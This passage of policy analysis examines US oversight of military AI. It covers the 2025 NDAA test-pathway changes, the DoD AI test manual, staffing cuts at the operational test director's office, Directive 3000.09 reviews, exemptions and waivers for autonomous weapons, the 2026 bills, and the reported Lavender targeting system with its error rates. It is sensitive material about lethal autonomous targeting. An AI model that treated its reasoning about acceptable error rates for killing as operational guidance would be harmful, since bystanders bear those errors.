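For AI, the most important exception is section 218 of the defense authorization act of 18 December 2025, which creates an alternative test pathway. It covers any program the Secretary designates and every "defense acquisition program relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after that date. These programs do not have to conduct an initial operational test, and the director may not insist on a particular test plan or on approving activities in advance. The section appears in the notes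 to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*.

In return, the service must write one strategy that covers both developmental and operational testing, and another for collecting data. The government owns all the raw test data. If the director oversees the program, he or she may see all the data at any time and must evaluate it throughout the program's life. That evaluation includes whether the program's staff are learning from the results fast enough. The contractor's data may count as well, with a process for independent validation "if needed".

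| Program | Who approves the operational test plan | What the director delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Major program, or one the director designates | The director | A report before full-rate production |
| Software program begun since 18 December 2025, under oversight | The service | Continuing evaluation of the data and a summary in the annual report |
| Smaller or middle-tier program that the director does not oversee | The service | No separate report |

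Section 218 removes the initial operational test for covered programs, which by definition include new software programs. Its wording, that each covered program "shall be exempt," looks stronger than the description in War on the Rocks, which says the section gives certain software programs access to alternative pathways without guaranteeing it. The section doesn't mention the director's report before full-rate production, so lawyers could disagree about whether an exempt program still needs one. Congress gave the Secretary until mid-June 2026 to issue guidance.

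The new pathway suits retrained models better than the old rules did, because with monthly access to the raw data, the director's office could find a new version's faults within weeks. However, the director can only describe those faults, and finding them depends on someone in the office having time to look at the data every month.

### What the AI manual asks for

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI, Manual 5000.101, covers systems on every acquisition pathway, whether or not the director oversees them. If the director oversees a system, the director must approve any departure from the manual.

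The manual requires programs to include a model card in their test strategy, a short document that describes the model's purpose, its performance under various conditions and its limits. A data card does the same for the training data. If the interceptor's data card showed that 300 of the 40,000 training images had snow in them, the official accepting the risk could spot the problem without reading a test report.

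The independent test data, which the developers may not see, should grow over time and represent real operating conditions. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place where the system will work. These measures would give the director a firm basis for calling a test inadequate. For example, a test set collected mostly under clear summer skies would score badly for a battery in Alaska, however accurate the classifier was on it.

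Testers must also examine whether the soldiers who use the system can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. Live-fire testing must include attempts to poison the data, deceive the model and extract information from it. All of this requires access that contractors may be reluctant to give, so under the manual, testers help write the contract and seek the training data, the trained model and details of how the developers trained it. A program that signs its contract before talking to the testers may have to pay extra for these things or go without.

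After fielding, the testers are also expected to support automated systems that raise an alert or disengage the model when it performs badly. For the interceptor, someone would have to compare the classifier's labels every night with what was actually in the sky, and most air-defence batteries have no one with that job.

The manual's exclusions follow from its focus on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It describes this as the area with the most mature test procedures. The manual therefore covers the interceptor's classifier, but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports or a program that learned to dogfight by trial and reward. The general rules on operational testing still apply to the two excluded systems, so testers must evaluate them without an agreed method. Oddly, the manual tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it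 defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, even though these occur mainly in the systems it excludes.

The manual may no longer apply as written. It has no expiry date, and the Pentagon's directives website hosts the December 2024 text. But the office that wrote it has since lost most of its civilian posts, under an order to drop work that the law does not require. Section 218 also exempts new software programs from any policy that requires a test master plan, the usual place for model cards, as long as the service writes the new strategies instead. A service could include the cards in those strategies, but section 218 does not require it to.

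Douglas Schmidt, who approved the manual as test director, later co-wrote *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. The paper argues that the Pentagon can field software-based capabilities "faster than they can be objectively assessed". The manual is good evidence for that, because it is two years old and does not cover generative AI.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director's office to shrink at once. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The order cut the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

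The office has regained some of the posts. The GAO report's figures for each part of the office add up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026. Space and strategic warfare went from 14 posts to 3 and back up to 9, while land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 to 4 and then to only 5. The staff in those five posts would probably be responsible for the Army's interceptor.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list also fell, by about a third, but the staff shrank faster. The office had about two programs per civilian post before the order, nearly six immediately afterwards, and nearly four in January 2026. These ratios are crude because they count administrative staff and leave out military officers. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts a similarly steep fall, from 251 programs to 152, though its figures differ from GAO's. Some programs left the list because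 they were cancelled or finished, but employees told GAO that the office had also decided that some no longer needed oversight. Those programs continued without their independent reviewer.

The reorganization also abolished the office's senior executive deputy directors, who had dealt with the military leaders of weapon programs on more equal terms. It ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research non-profit that held the office's test data, and for about two months the staff could not use that data properly. Without data, an action officer cannot check what the Army says about the interceptor.

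GAO's most widely quoted finding is that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The finding comes from what the remaining action officers told the auditors, and it does not establish that any particular weapon now in use has a hidden fault. The officers have an interest in a larger office, but they also know better than anyone which programs they no longer have time to examine. Undocumented shortfalls would be hard to prove because auditors would have no record of them to check.

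An undocumented shortfall is worse for risk acceptance than a documented one. An official can accept, reduce or refuse a documented risk that the classifier will fail in snow. If nobody has documented the risk, nobody grades it, the users' representative has nothing to object to, and the battery bears a risk that nobody has accepted.

Hegseth's criticism of testing had some basis. A December 2025 GAO audit found that the department's policies for conventional and middle-tier programs largely failed to reflect good practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. When testers arrive at the end, testing is slow and expensive, and the faults they find are hard to fix. But removing the reviewers does not bring testers in earlier. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's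 office.

Congress responded in the same act that created the alternative pathway. The Secretary must now request enough money for the director to do the job, and must fund contracts with outside research centres. The director must also make sure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, which is an awkward duty for an official who is supposed to be independent of it. According to the letter, the department is breaking the funding rule. GAO more cautiously asks Congress to consider whether the director's existing authority over staffing is sufficient. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many people it needed.

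### The end of public test reports

Each year the director must send Congress a report on the previous year's testing. The report must assess every waiver of test requirements and every deviation from them, so it is a rare record of when the department relaxed its own rules. If the director submits a classified or otherwise restricted version, the director must also submit an unrestricted one. For decades anyone could read these reports. The latest, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is dated March 2026.

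On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, says that Amy Henninger, the test director, ordered the removal and that the reports moved to a network that requires a military access card. The department called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. An automatically written OECD summary, *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), says the department worried that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of weapons' vulnerabilities.

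That worry is reasonable. A sentence about a radar's reliability in one year's report and a sentence about its software in another may each be harmless alone, but a language model can read all 25 volumes in minutes. But the removal came too late to protect the old reports. On 17 August POGO could still open them at their old addresses, and it has since published its own archive. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted copies surely had them already. The argument is stronger for future reports, which nobody has copied yet. The next one is due on 31 January 2027.

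It is doubtful that the law allows this. The letter from Warren's office relies on the requirement for an unrestricted version, but that provision only requires the director to give that version to Congress. POGO makes the better argument, citing another statute that requires the department to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress.

Congress can still read about the interceptor if it is on the oversight list. Allies who may buy it, reporters, and the families of the soldiers who use it can only ask a member of Congress about it. Pressure from these groups is one of the few things that can make a negative report hard to ignore.

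### Advice or veto

Under current law, the director advises on whether a weapon is ready and someone else decides. The main argument for this is that the decider can weigh needs that a tester cannot see. Besides how an interceptor performed on the range, the decider knows, or should know, how many drones attacked the base last month, what the battery uses now and when something better will arrive. Given those facts, a weapon that fails its specification may still be far better than nothing.

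The Predator supports this argument, because a director with a veto could have kept it out of Afghanistan for faults that mattered less there than on the test range. A veto might also have made the report less candid. Christie could be blunt partly because the Air Force was free to ignore him. If a finding of "not effective" ends a program, the service and its contractor will dispute the wording, and a cautious director may settle for "effective with limitations".

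The counterargument is that advice has no force if nobody pays for it or sees it, and the events of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence for that. The law relies on an independent expert to examine the weapon and report before the decision. In February 2026, about 95 of the 110 middle-tier programs had no one in the director's office doing this. For weapons that go into early use, the report may come after the decision. An official who goes ahead without the advice has not weighed it against operational needs. Even advice that is seen may not stop a program, since Congress received the Predator report and the Air Force carried on.

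A veto would not fix this. A director with five civilian posts for land warfare would have to either approve programs that the staff had not studied or block them until someone had time to study them. Approving the interceptor without study would give it an unearned endorsement, and blocking it would leave bases undefended because of a staffing problem in the Pentagon. A veto also would not cover programs outside the director's oversight.

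The director's power to reject test plans is easier to defend. A commander may know far better than a tester how badly a base needs the interceptor, but deciding how many helicopter passes a test needs, or whether simulated snow is good enough, takes a tester's expertise. Congress has nevertheless removed this power for new software programs, where inadequate tests are hardest to recognise from the results. Regular access to raw data is a partial substitute, if the director's office gets enough people to use it.

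The director should be able to stop the Army from counting sixty passes flown in clear weather as an operational test, but should not be able to keep the interceptor from a base that drones attack every night.

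## Senior approval and waivers for autonomous weapons

Three senior officials can veto some autonomous weapons, a power the test director lacks. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, bars the services from developing or fielding these weapons until all three approve. This review is in addition to the ordinary decisions on safety, testing and production. The interceptor may not go through it, because the Directive exempts many defensive weapons and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the need is urgent.

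### The 2023 text and the overdue update

The last published version of the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for a yearly review of the policy. By early December no updated text was public. The department may have issued one without publishing it, but outsiders can check a weapon only against the 2023 text.

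NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to test their AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable and controllable. It does not say which approvals or exemptions should change, so officials could cite the call for speed to widen the exemptions or the call for reliability to narrow them.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). An adversary who knew how to fool a classifier would then have a reason to cause such an accident.

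### Which weapons need the review

Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends mainly on who selects the target. Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and track them and control when it fires. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

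Autonomous weapons need senior review unless their intended use is exempt. The exemptions cover:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that arrive very fast or in very large numbers. They may target only materiel, which means equipment, not people.
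- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as a radio beam that stalls an engine.

The exemption for defending bases makes sense because if twenty drones arrive at once and a soldier has to approve each shot, most of the drones will hit before the soldier can approve firing at them.

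The Directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters probably belongs in the last group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The argument has force, because an officer who picks from a list that software compiled counts as having selected the target. But three senior officials could not review every update to every such program. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Directive also does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

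### Two interceptors in the flow chart

The Department of Defense directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. It begins with whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether the weapon is only for semi-autonomous use, then covers the other exemptions. The weapon goes to the senior officials only if every answer is no. Otherwise, it returns to the ordinary acquisition process.

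Suppose the interceptor defends a base against drones, and a soldier must approve every launch. It is semi-autonomous, so it is exempt at the chart's first question. If the Army adds a mode for mass attacks, in which the interceptor fires by itself and the soldier has ten seconds to cancel, it is no longer purely semi-autonomous. It is still exempt because its targets are drones, people work on the base, and a soldier supervises it.

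The exemption is doubtful if the soldier has only two seconds to cancel, because supervision requires a real ability to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. If the soldier also can't steer the interceptor away in flight, the weapon needs senior review. The program has an interest in claiming that two seconds is enough, so testers should measure how often soldiers stop a mistaken launch in that time.

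If the same aircraft carried a warhead and a classifier trained to recognise enemy soldiers, and were sent to search a valley, it would need senior approval before development and again before fielding, unless an operator selected each target, which would make it semi-autonomous and exempt. The exemptions for defending bases and vehicles would not apply, however closely someone supervised the aircraft, because they cover only materiel targets. The exemption for non-lethal weapons would not apply because the aircraft uses lethal force.

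| Version | The soldier's part | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Defends a staffed base against drones | Approves every launch | No |
| Defends a staffed base against drones | Can stop a wrong engagement in time | No |
| Defends a staffed base against drones | Cannot stop it in time | Yes |
| Hunts people | Selects each person or a specific group | No |
| Hunts people | Selects only the area to search | Yes, even with supervision |

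"A specific group" is the phrase most likely to cause arguments. The Directive gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and it rules out general classes such as one model of tank. By analogy, "the patrol now crossing that bridge" would probably qualify, but "any armed man in the valley" would not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm of drones sent after a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the definitions do not settle whether the swarm may search for them one by one. A weapon hunting people would often run into this problem, because people scatter more easily than tanks and are harder to tell apart.

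The exemptions also depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, which may not include everything the weapon can do. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate on their own but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by Anduril, which could plausibly count as autonomous, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A setting or a standing order may be all that makes such a weapon exempt. The Directive deals with this by forbidding combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. For example, a commander may not reconfigure a base's defensive interceptor to seek out targets without that approval, even if the war is going badly.

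The exemption from senior review for base defence does not depend on how well the classifier works or what else is flying nearby, so an interceptor beside a busy airport gets the same exemption as one in an empty desert. But an unstaffed radar station is not an "installation with personnel", so on a plain reading an interceptor that defends one needs senior review, although it probably endangers fewer people.

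An exempt weapon still goes through testing, legal review and the ordinary safety process. Under acquisition guidance, the program is also supposed to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A memorandum of 5 November 2026 directs the services to send completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to the Pentagon's General Counsel through a counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

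### What the senior officials must see

Suppose the Army submits the hunter for review. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Formal development begins at Milestone B for major programs and after the preliminary design review for others.

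There is little to test at this stage, so the officials examine designs and plans. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", limits each engagement in time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot stay within its limits, it must break off or ask an operator. The officials also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool the weapon.

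Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the one for research. The officials now have to verify what the Army has actually built and done:

- The Army has demonstrated that the hunter's controls, training and doctrine let people exercise appropriate judgment.
- Testers have assessed its performance and reliability under realistic conditions.
- Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
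- Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.
- Lawyers have completed a full legal review.

A working group supports the officials at both stages. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal and AI offices, the Joint Staff and the test director's office. The test director can therefore object through a representative but does not vote on the approval.

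The Directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes and middle-tier programs, so the Army cannot avoid senior review by leaving a few experimental autonomous weapons with a unit for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

The Directive sets no maximum error rate. Testers must assess the hunter's performance more thoroughly the more harm a mistake could do. The officials are to verify that the system minimises failures, which the Directive defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they decide what is acceptable. If tests show that the hunter mistakes one farmer in 500 for a soldier, the lawyers may object, but the Directive does not automatically bar the three officials from approving it.

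The senior review is therefore another form of risk acceptance, at a higher level than the safety process. A single error limit for all autonomous weapons would make little sense, because a rate that is tolerable against ships in open water could be appalling in a town. But each approval should at least record the error rate the officials accepted and the conditions in which testers measured it. The Directive makes the research under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so its drafters evidently thought numbers would be useful.

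"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is even harder to test, because the Directive does not define it. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy covering everything from ship defences to swarms, but it also means that two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the rules.

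### When a modified weapon must return

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ", so that it falls outside what the officials approved. If a weapon was approved to hunt soldiers in an empty valley, moving it to a city would surely count, as would training it to attack anyone carrying a radio. Retraining it on more pictures of the same soldiers in snow probably would not.

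The Directive does not specify who decides whether a difference is substantial. The working group will advise a service that asks, but a service that considers its change minor has no reason to ask. Much therefore depends on how the officials word the original approval. An approval for "a system for locating enemy personnel" would cover almost any later version, while one that names the model version, the region and the types of target would require the Army to seek a new approval within months.

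The senior approval process is looser than the safety process, so retraining the hunter could void its safety risk acceptance but leave its senior approval intact. The Department of Defense directive requires testing after such changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse. However, it leaves much of the detail to the test director, whose staff for land warfare is now very small.

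### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the Vice Chairman may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver removes the need for senior approval before development and before fielding. The rest of the Directive still applies, so the weapon would still need realistic testing, trained operators, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. However, senior officials would not have to verify that it met these requirements.

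The senior review matters most when a program is rushed. A program hurrying to relieve a surrounded unit is likely to cut testing short, and someone outside the service would notice this during the review. The Directive does not define "urgent military need", limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review once the emergency is over.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the annual defense policy act, fills part of the gap. It requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the Directive or a successor to it. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and give its expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The hunter could be in use for a month before the committees hear of it, and the notice does not have to list the tests the hunter failed or skipped.

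The board that Hegseth created in January 2026 may provide a second way around the review, because it can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the Directive is policy. If the board waived the testing rules that an urgent-need waiver leaves in place, the department's lawyers could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the Directive and that the department did not have to notify Congress. That argument would be weak if the waiver concerned the Directive's own requirements, but the law would be better if it settled the question.

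### What is known about actual use

Very little information about senior reviews is public. According to a 2019 statement, the Directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo one, seven years after it was first issued. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had been "tight-lipped" since the 2023 revision about which weapons they had reviewed and with what result.

In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but no direct official statement that it had not. The Directive allows such a deployment once the right officials approve, so the article goes too far in reading it as not currently authorising any. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to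 Breaking Defense.

The public evidence does not show why there were no reviews up to 2019. The services may have had no interest in weapons that choose their own targets, or the need for three senior signatures may have deterred them. They may also have designed or described their weapons to fit the exemptions, and only this last explanation would mean that the review was failing.

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires an annual report to the congressional defense committees listing the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, refused or are still reviewing, and those that have received waivers. The first report was due on 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends in 2029. The following year's act extended the reports to cover legal reviews.

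However, the required lists leave out exempt weapons. The Army could field hundreds of interceptors that fire by themselves to defend bases, and the department could still truthfully send Congress four empty lists. A fifth list could show which weapons programs had declared exempt and why. It would take little work to produce, because the programs are already supposed to document those decisions.

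### Whether the exceptions hollow out the review

In 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit the use of waivers. They also want national law and an international treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons. The process offers outsiders little assurance if the officials can approve any weapon, the Deputy Secretary can waive their review, and the public learns of neither decision.

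Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision of the Directive helped programs by clarifying what they had to do, without adding major new limits. A program manager who can consult a flow chart and a working group is less likely to abandon a useful weapon out of fear that the rules forbid it.

The waiver can also be defended on democratic grounds. Testers can estimate how many bystanders the hunter will mistake for soldiers, but whether to accept that number to save a surrounded unit is a political judgement. The Deputy Secretary, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, is a suitable person to make it. NSPM-11 similarly says that trust in the military rests on a chain of accountability running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders.

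This is a good argument for having a waiver, as long as the Deputy Secretary sees the test results and Congress is notified. It doesn't justify the exemptions, because no political leader is responsible for them. If a program records that the interceptor is a supervised defence of a staffed base, neither the Deputy Secretary nor Congress has to be told. The exemptions probably let far more weapons through than the waiver does, although the waiver attracts more suspicion because it sounds like an escape clause.

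Most of those weapons should be exempt from senior approval. A supervised interceptor that shoots at drones over a remote outpost endangers few people, and making the soldiers there wait for three signatures could get them killed. The exemption is harder to justify where many other aircraft are flying or the wreckage would fall on houses.

### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), known as the HALO Act, would write both reviews into law and narrow the exemption. The exemption would still cover the defense of bases and crewed platforms, except where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. In those cases, the senior officials would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. An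 interceptor beside an airport would probably need the review, and the officials would have to ask whether sixty clean passes were enough.

The bill would also exempt a semi-autonomous weapon only if it lacked the *capability* to act autonomously, so a standing order would no longer be enough to spare a drone like the Altius from review. Another clause would require uncrewed weapons to be designed not to choose new targets after losing contact with their operators. That would rule out some of the hunter's most useful missions, since jamming is why armies want a weapon that can operate without contact.

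The drawback would be delay. Many bases are close to towns, and Vincent reported that Hegseth's November memorandum tells officials to record delays to counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction". The officials could limit the delay by approving a type of interceptor once for a defined range of surroundings, instead of reviewing it base by base. Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

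That committee adopted a different text two days later, in its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They would put the existing review into law and spell out some of what human judgment requires, including human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fallback to manual control and records of how it selected its targets. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

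The repository may be the most valuable part, because it would give officials reviewing a modified hunter a record of what earlier versions did in the field, which no range test can supply. The committee would also make the test director responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. Congress would have to fund that work too, since the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's budget by two-thirds.

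The provisions have committee approval, but both chambers must pass the same text before the President can sign them into law. The House has its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, which the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists for floor action. Unless the provisions become law, the Pentagon can issue a new directive that widens the exemptions or drops the senior review. A weapon that no longer needs review also needs no waiver, so there would be none to report to Congress.

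## What program managers, service chiefs and combatant commanders decide

Most military AI never reaches the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. Decisions about it fall mainly to a program manager, a service chief and a combatant commander, none of whom controls the whole process from testing to combat use. The table shows what each can do about the interceptor.

| Office | Can approve | Can refuse | Can only ask for |
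|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Medium and low safety risks; small changes to what the weapon must do | To sign for those risks | Acceptance of serious and high risks; production |
| Service chief | What the Army requires of the weapon; which units get it first | To issue it, unless the Secretary of the Army overrules | A production decision; a longer test |
| Combatant commander | Its use in an operation, within the rules of engagement | To use it | New equipment; repair of a known fault |

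### Program managers prepare the case

Under section 1732 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, program managers normally report to the portfolio acquisition executive, who reports to the component acquisition executive. Program managers have less authority than service chiefs or combatant commanders but more influence over the evidence. The interceptor program manager's staff grade its hazards, plan its developmental tests and write the briefing that a more senior official reads before signing. If the staff mention sixty clean passes but not that the same six helicopters flew all of them, the official is unlikely to notice the omission.

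A program manager can refuse to accept a medium or low risk and spend the program's money on a fix instead. The manager can also change what the weapon has to do. Under the Department of War's transformation strategy, program managers may trade away requirements within set thresholds to deliver sooner. Larger trades go to the portfolio acquisition executive, who consults the users.

The strategy also proposes rewarding program managers who take risks that turn out well, but some outcomes take longer to appear than others. Delivering the interceptor on time counts as a success immediately, while a classifier that mistakes one helicopter in a thousand for a drone may be in use for years before the interceptor hits a helicopter. Longer postings would help, and *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026) lists a four-year minimum for program managers and portfolio executives among the planned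 changes. Many of them would then still be in the job when units began to report faults.

### Service chiefs set the requirement

Service chiefs equip the force but are mostly outside the chain that buys its weapons. Section 7014 of title 10 gives the civilian office of the Secretary of the Army sole responsibility for acquisition within the Army's headquarters, and the Chief of Staff works under the secretary. Section 1732 requires the portfolio acquisition executive to coordinate with the service chief when changing requirements or performance objectives, and to keep the chief informed about tradeoffs among cost, schedule and performance. It does not require the chief's consent, so a chief who objects has to persuade the secretary.

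The services' main power is over the requirements a new weapon must meet, and it grew in November 2025. Until then, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from across the services, validated many of these requirements. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) directed the council to stop validating the services' own requirements as far as the law allows. A requirement now stays under joint review only if the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a memo giving the legal reason.

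Changing a requirement can remove a test deficiency without improving the system. The interceptor's classifier caught 91 per cent of hostile drones, below the 95 per cent specified. If the Army lowers the specification to 90 per cent, the classifier passes and nobody has to accept a shortfall, although it still misses 9 of every 100 hostile drones.

Lowering the requirement may be the right decision, since the 95 per cent may have been a staff officer's guess and the last four percentage points could take two years to achieve. But the Army would then have accepted a known weakness without recording it as one. It should keep the old figure, the test result and the reason for the change in the same file. The operational testers offer some protection, because they can report that too many drones get through even if the new specification permits it.

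The chief also influences which units receive the interceptor first and how they train with it. Sending the first batteries to remote outposts instead of bases near airports would reduce the danger to friendly aircraft more than most software changes. A chief who has lost confidence in a weapon can also try to change the requirement behind it, because section 1732 lets the portfolio acquisition executive end development of anything that no longer matches a requirement.

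### Combatant commanders ask for equipment and decide on its use

Section 164 of title 10 gives combatant commanders authority over the operations of the forces assigned to them. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command have their own acquisition powers, but the other commanders buy very little and must ask the services for equipment. When the Department of War cut back the joint requirements process, it kept the Joint Staff responsible for receiving and ranking those requests and told it to simplify the procedure for urgent ones.

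A commander who receives the interceptor can refuse to use it or set tighter limits than the Army did. Suppose 40 friendly helicopters pass the base each day. After 60 test passes without an error, the testers still cannot rule out an error rate of 4.9 per cent, or about two misclassified helicopters a day. Officials in Washington do not know the flight schedule well enough to set limits around it, but the commander could keep the interceptor switched off during scheduled flights or require a soldier to see each target before launch.

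However, the commander can act on these figures only if someone passes them on. A commander who reads only that the interceptor was "tested against friendly aircraft" would not learn that the test consisted of sixty passes. The commander also cannot correct the classifier. If it fails in fog, the commander can ask the Army for a better version and meanwhile keep it off on foggy nights, even though the base may need it most then.

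### Lavender and the ten per cent

The best-known account of a military knowingly accepting an AI system's error rate in war comes from Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

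According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged, about two weeks into the war. They judged that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly, and the army then approved its large-scale use. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

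At an error rate of 10 per cent, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. If the staff checked 300 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. These figures assume that the checkers identified militants correctly, since they were comparing Lavender's classifications with their own judgement. They also assume that the army kept the same cut-off score afterwards, but the officers told Abraham that the number of suspects changed with the cut-off.

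The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence, and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives. Both accounts could be partly true, since the military was describing what its rules require and the officers were describing what they did. Outsiders cannot determine how often analysts made a proper check.

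If the officers' account is right, the army did better than the many armies that have used intelligence sources without ever measuring how often they were wrong. But a figure of 90 per cent should have led to a more careful check of each person. A 20-second check that the target was male could catch hardly any of the errors, because they were about whether the person belonged to an armed group. The army that needed the targets also ran the sample and judged the result good enough, with no outside tester to object. This does not settle whether its commanders are legally responsible for the resulting deaths.

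An American commander could face a similar decision, because software that only recommends targets would probably not need senior review. The commander would have to ask what the error rate was, how many cases it was based on, and how the people approving strikes could find mistakes.

### How the faster routes move the decision

The urgent route usually starts with a commander's request. Testers do only as much before deployment as the deadline allows, so the official who approves fielding knows little about the weapon despite knowing a lot about why it is needed.

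For this route, section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003 required testers to make an operational assessment and report any deficiency to the official deciding whether to deploy the weapon. The department's procedures could not require a deficiency to be the determining factor, so the official could refuse a faulty weapon but did not have to.

This rule is sensible for faults that testers have found. It is less helpful for untested conditions, because a short assessment is likely to leave many of them, and testers can report only the ones they think of.

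Rapid fielding, one of the two middle-tier routes, is for products that need little development. Production must begin within six months of the program's start, and the service must finish fielding within five years. That leaves no time for a long test campaign, so the service relies heavily on evidence from earlier use or from the manufacturer. The most important decision is therefore the first one, whether the product is mature enough for this route. If a company has tested its classifier only at civilian airports in Arizona, an official who accepts it as mature has taken on most of the risk before Army testers try it against drones.

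The Department of War's strategy moves middle-tier approvals to the lowest level the rules allow. It also replaces the standing advisory boards with a data system that will flag programs with worrying figures on cost, schedule or performance. Boards will meet only to consider exceptions. A program that runs few tests will produce few worrying figures, so the system should also flag conditions that nobody has tested.

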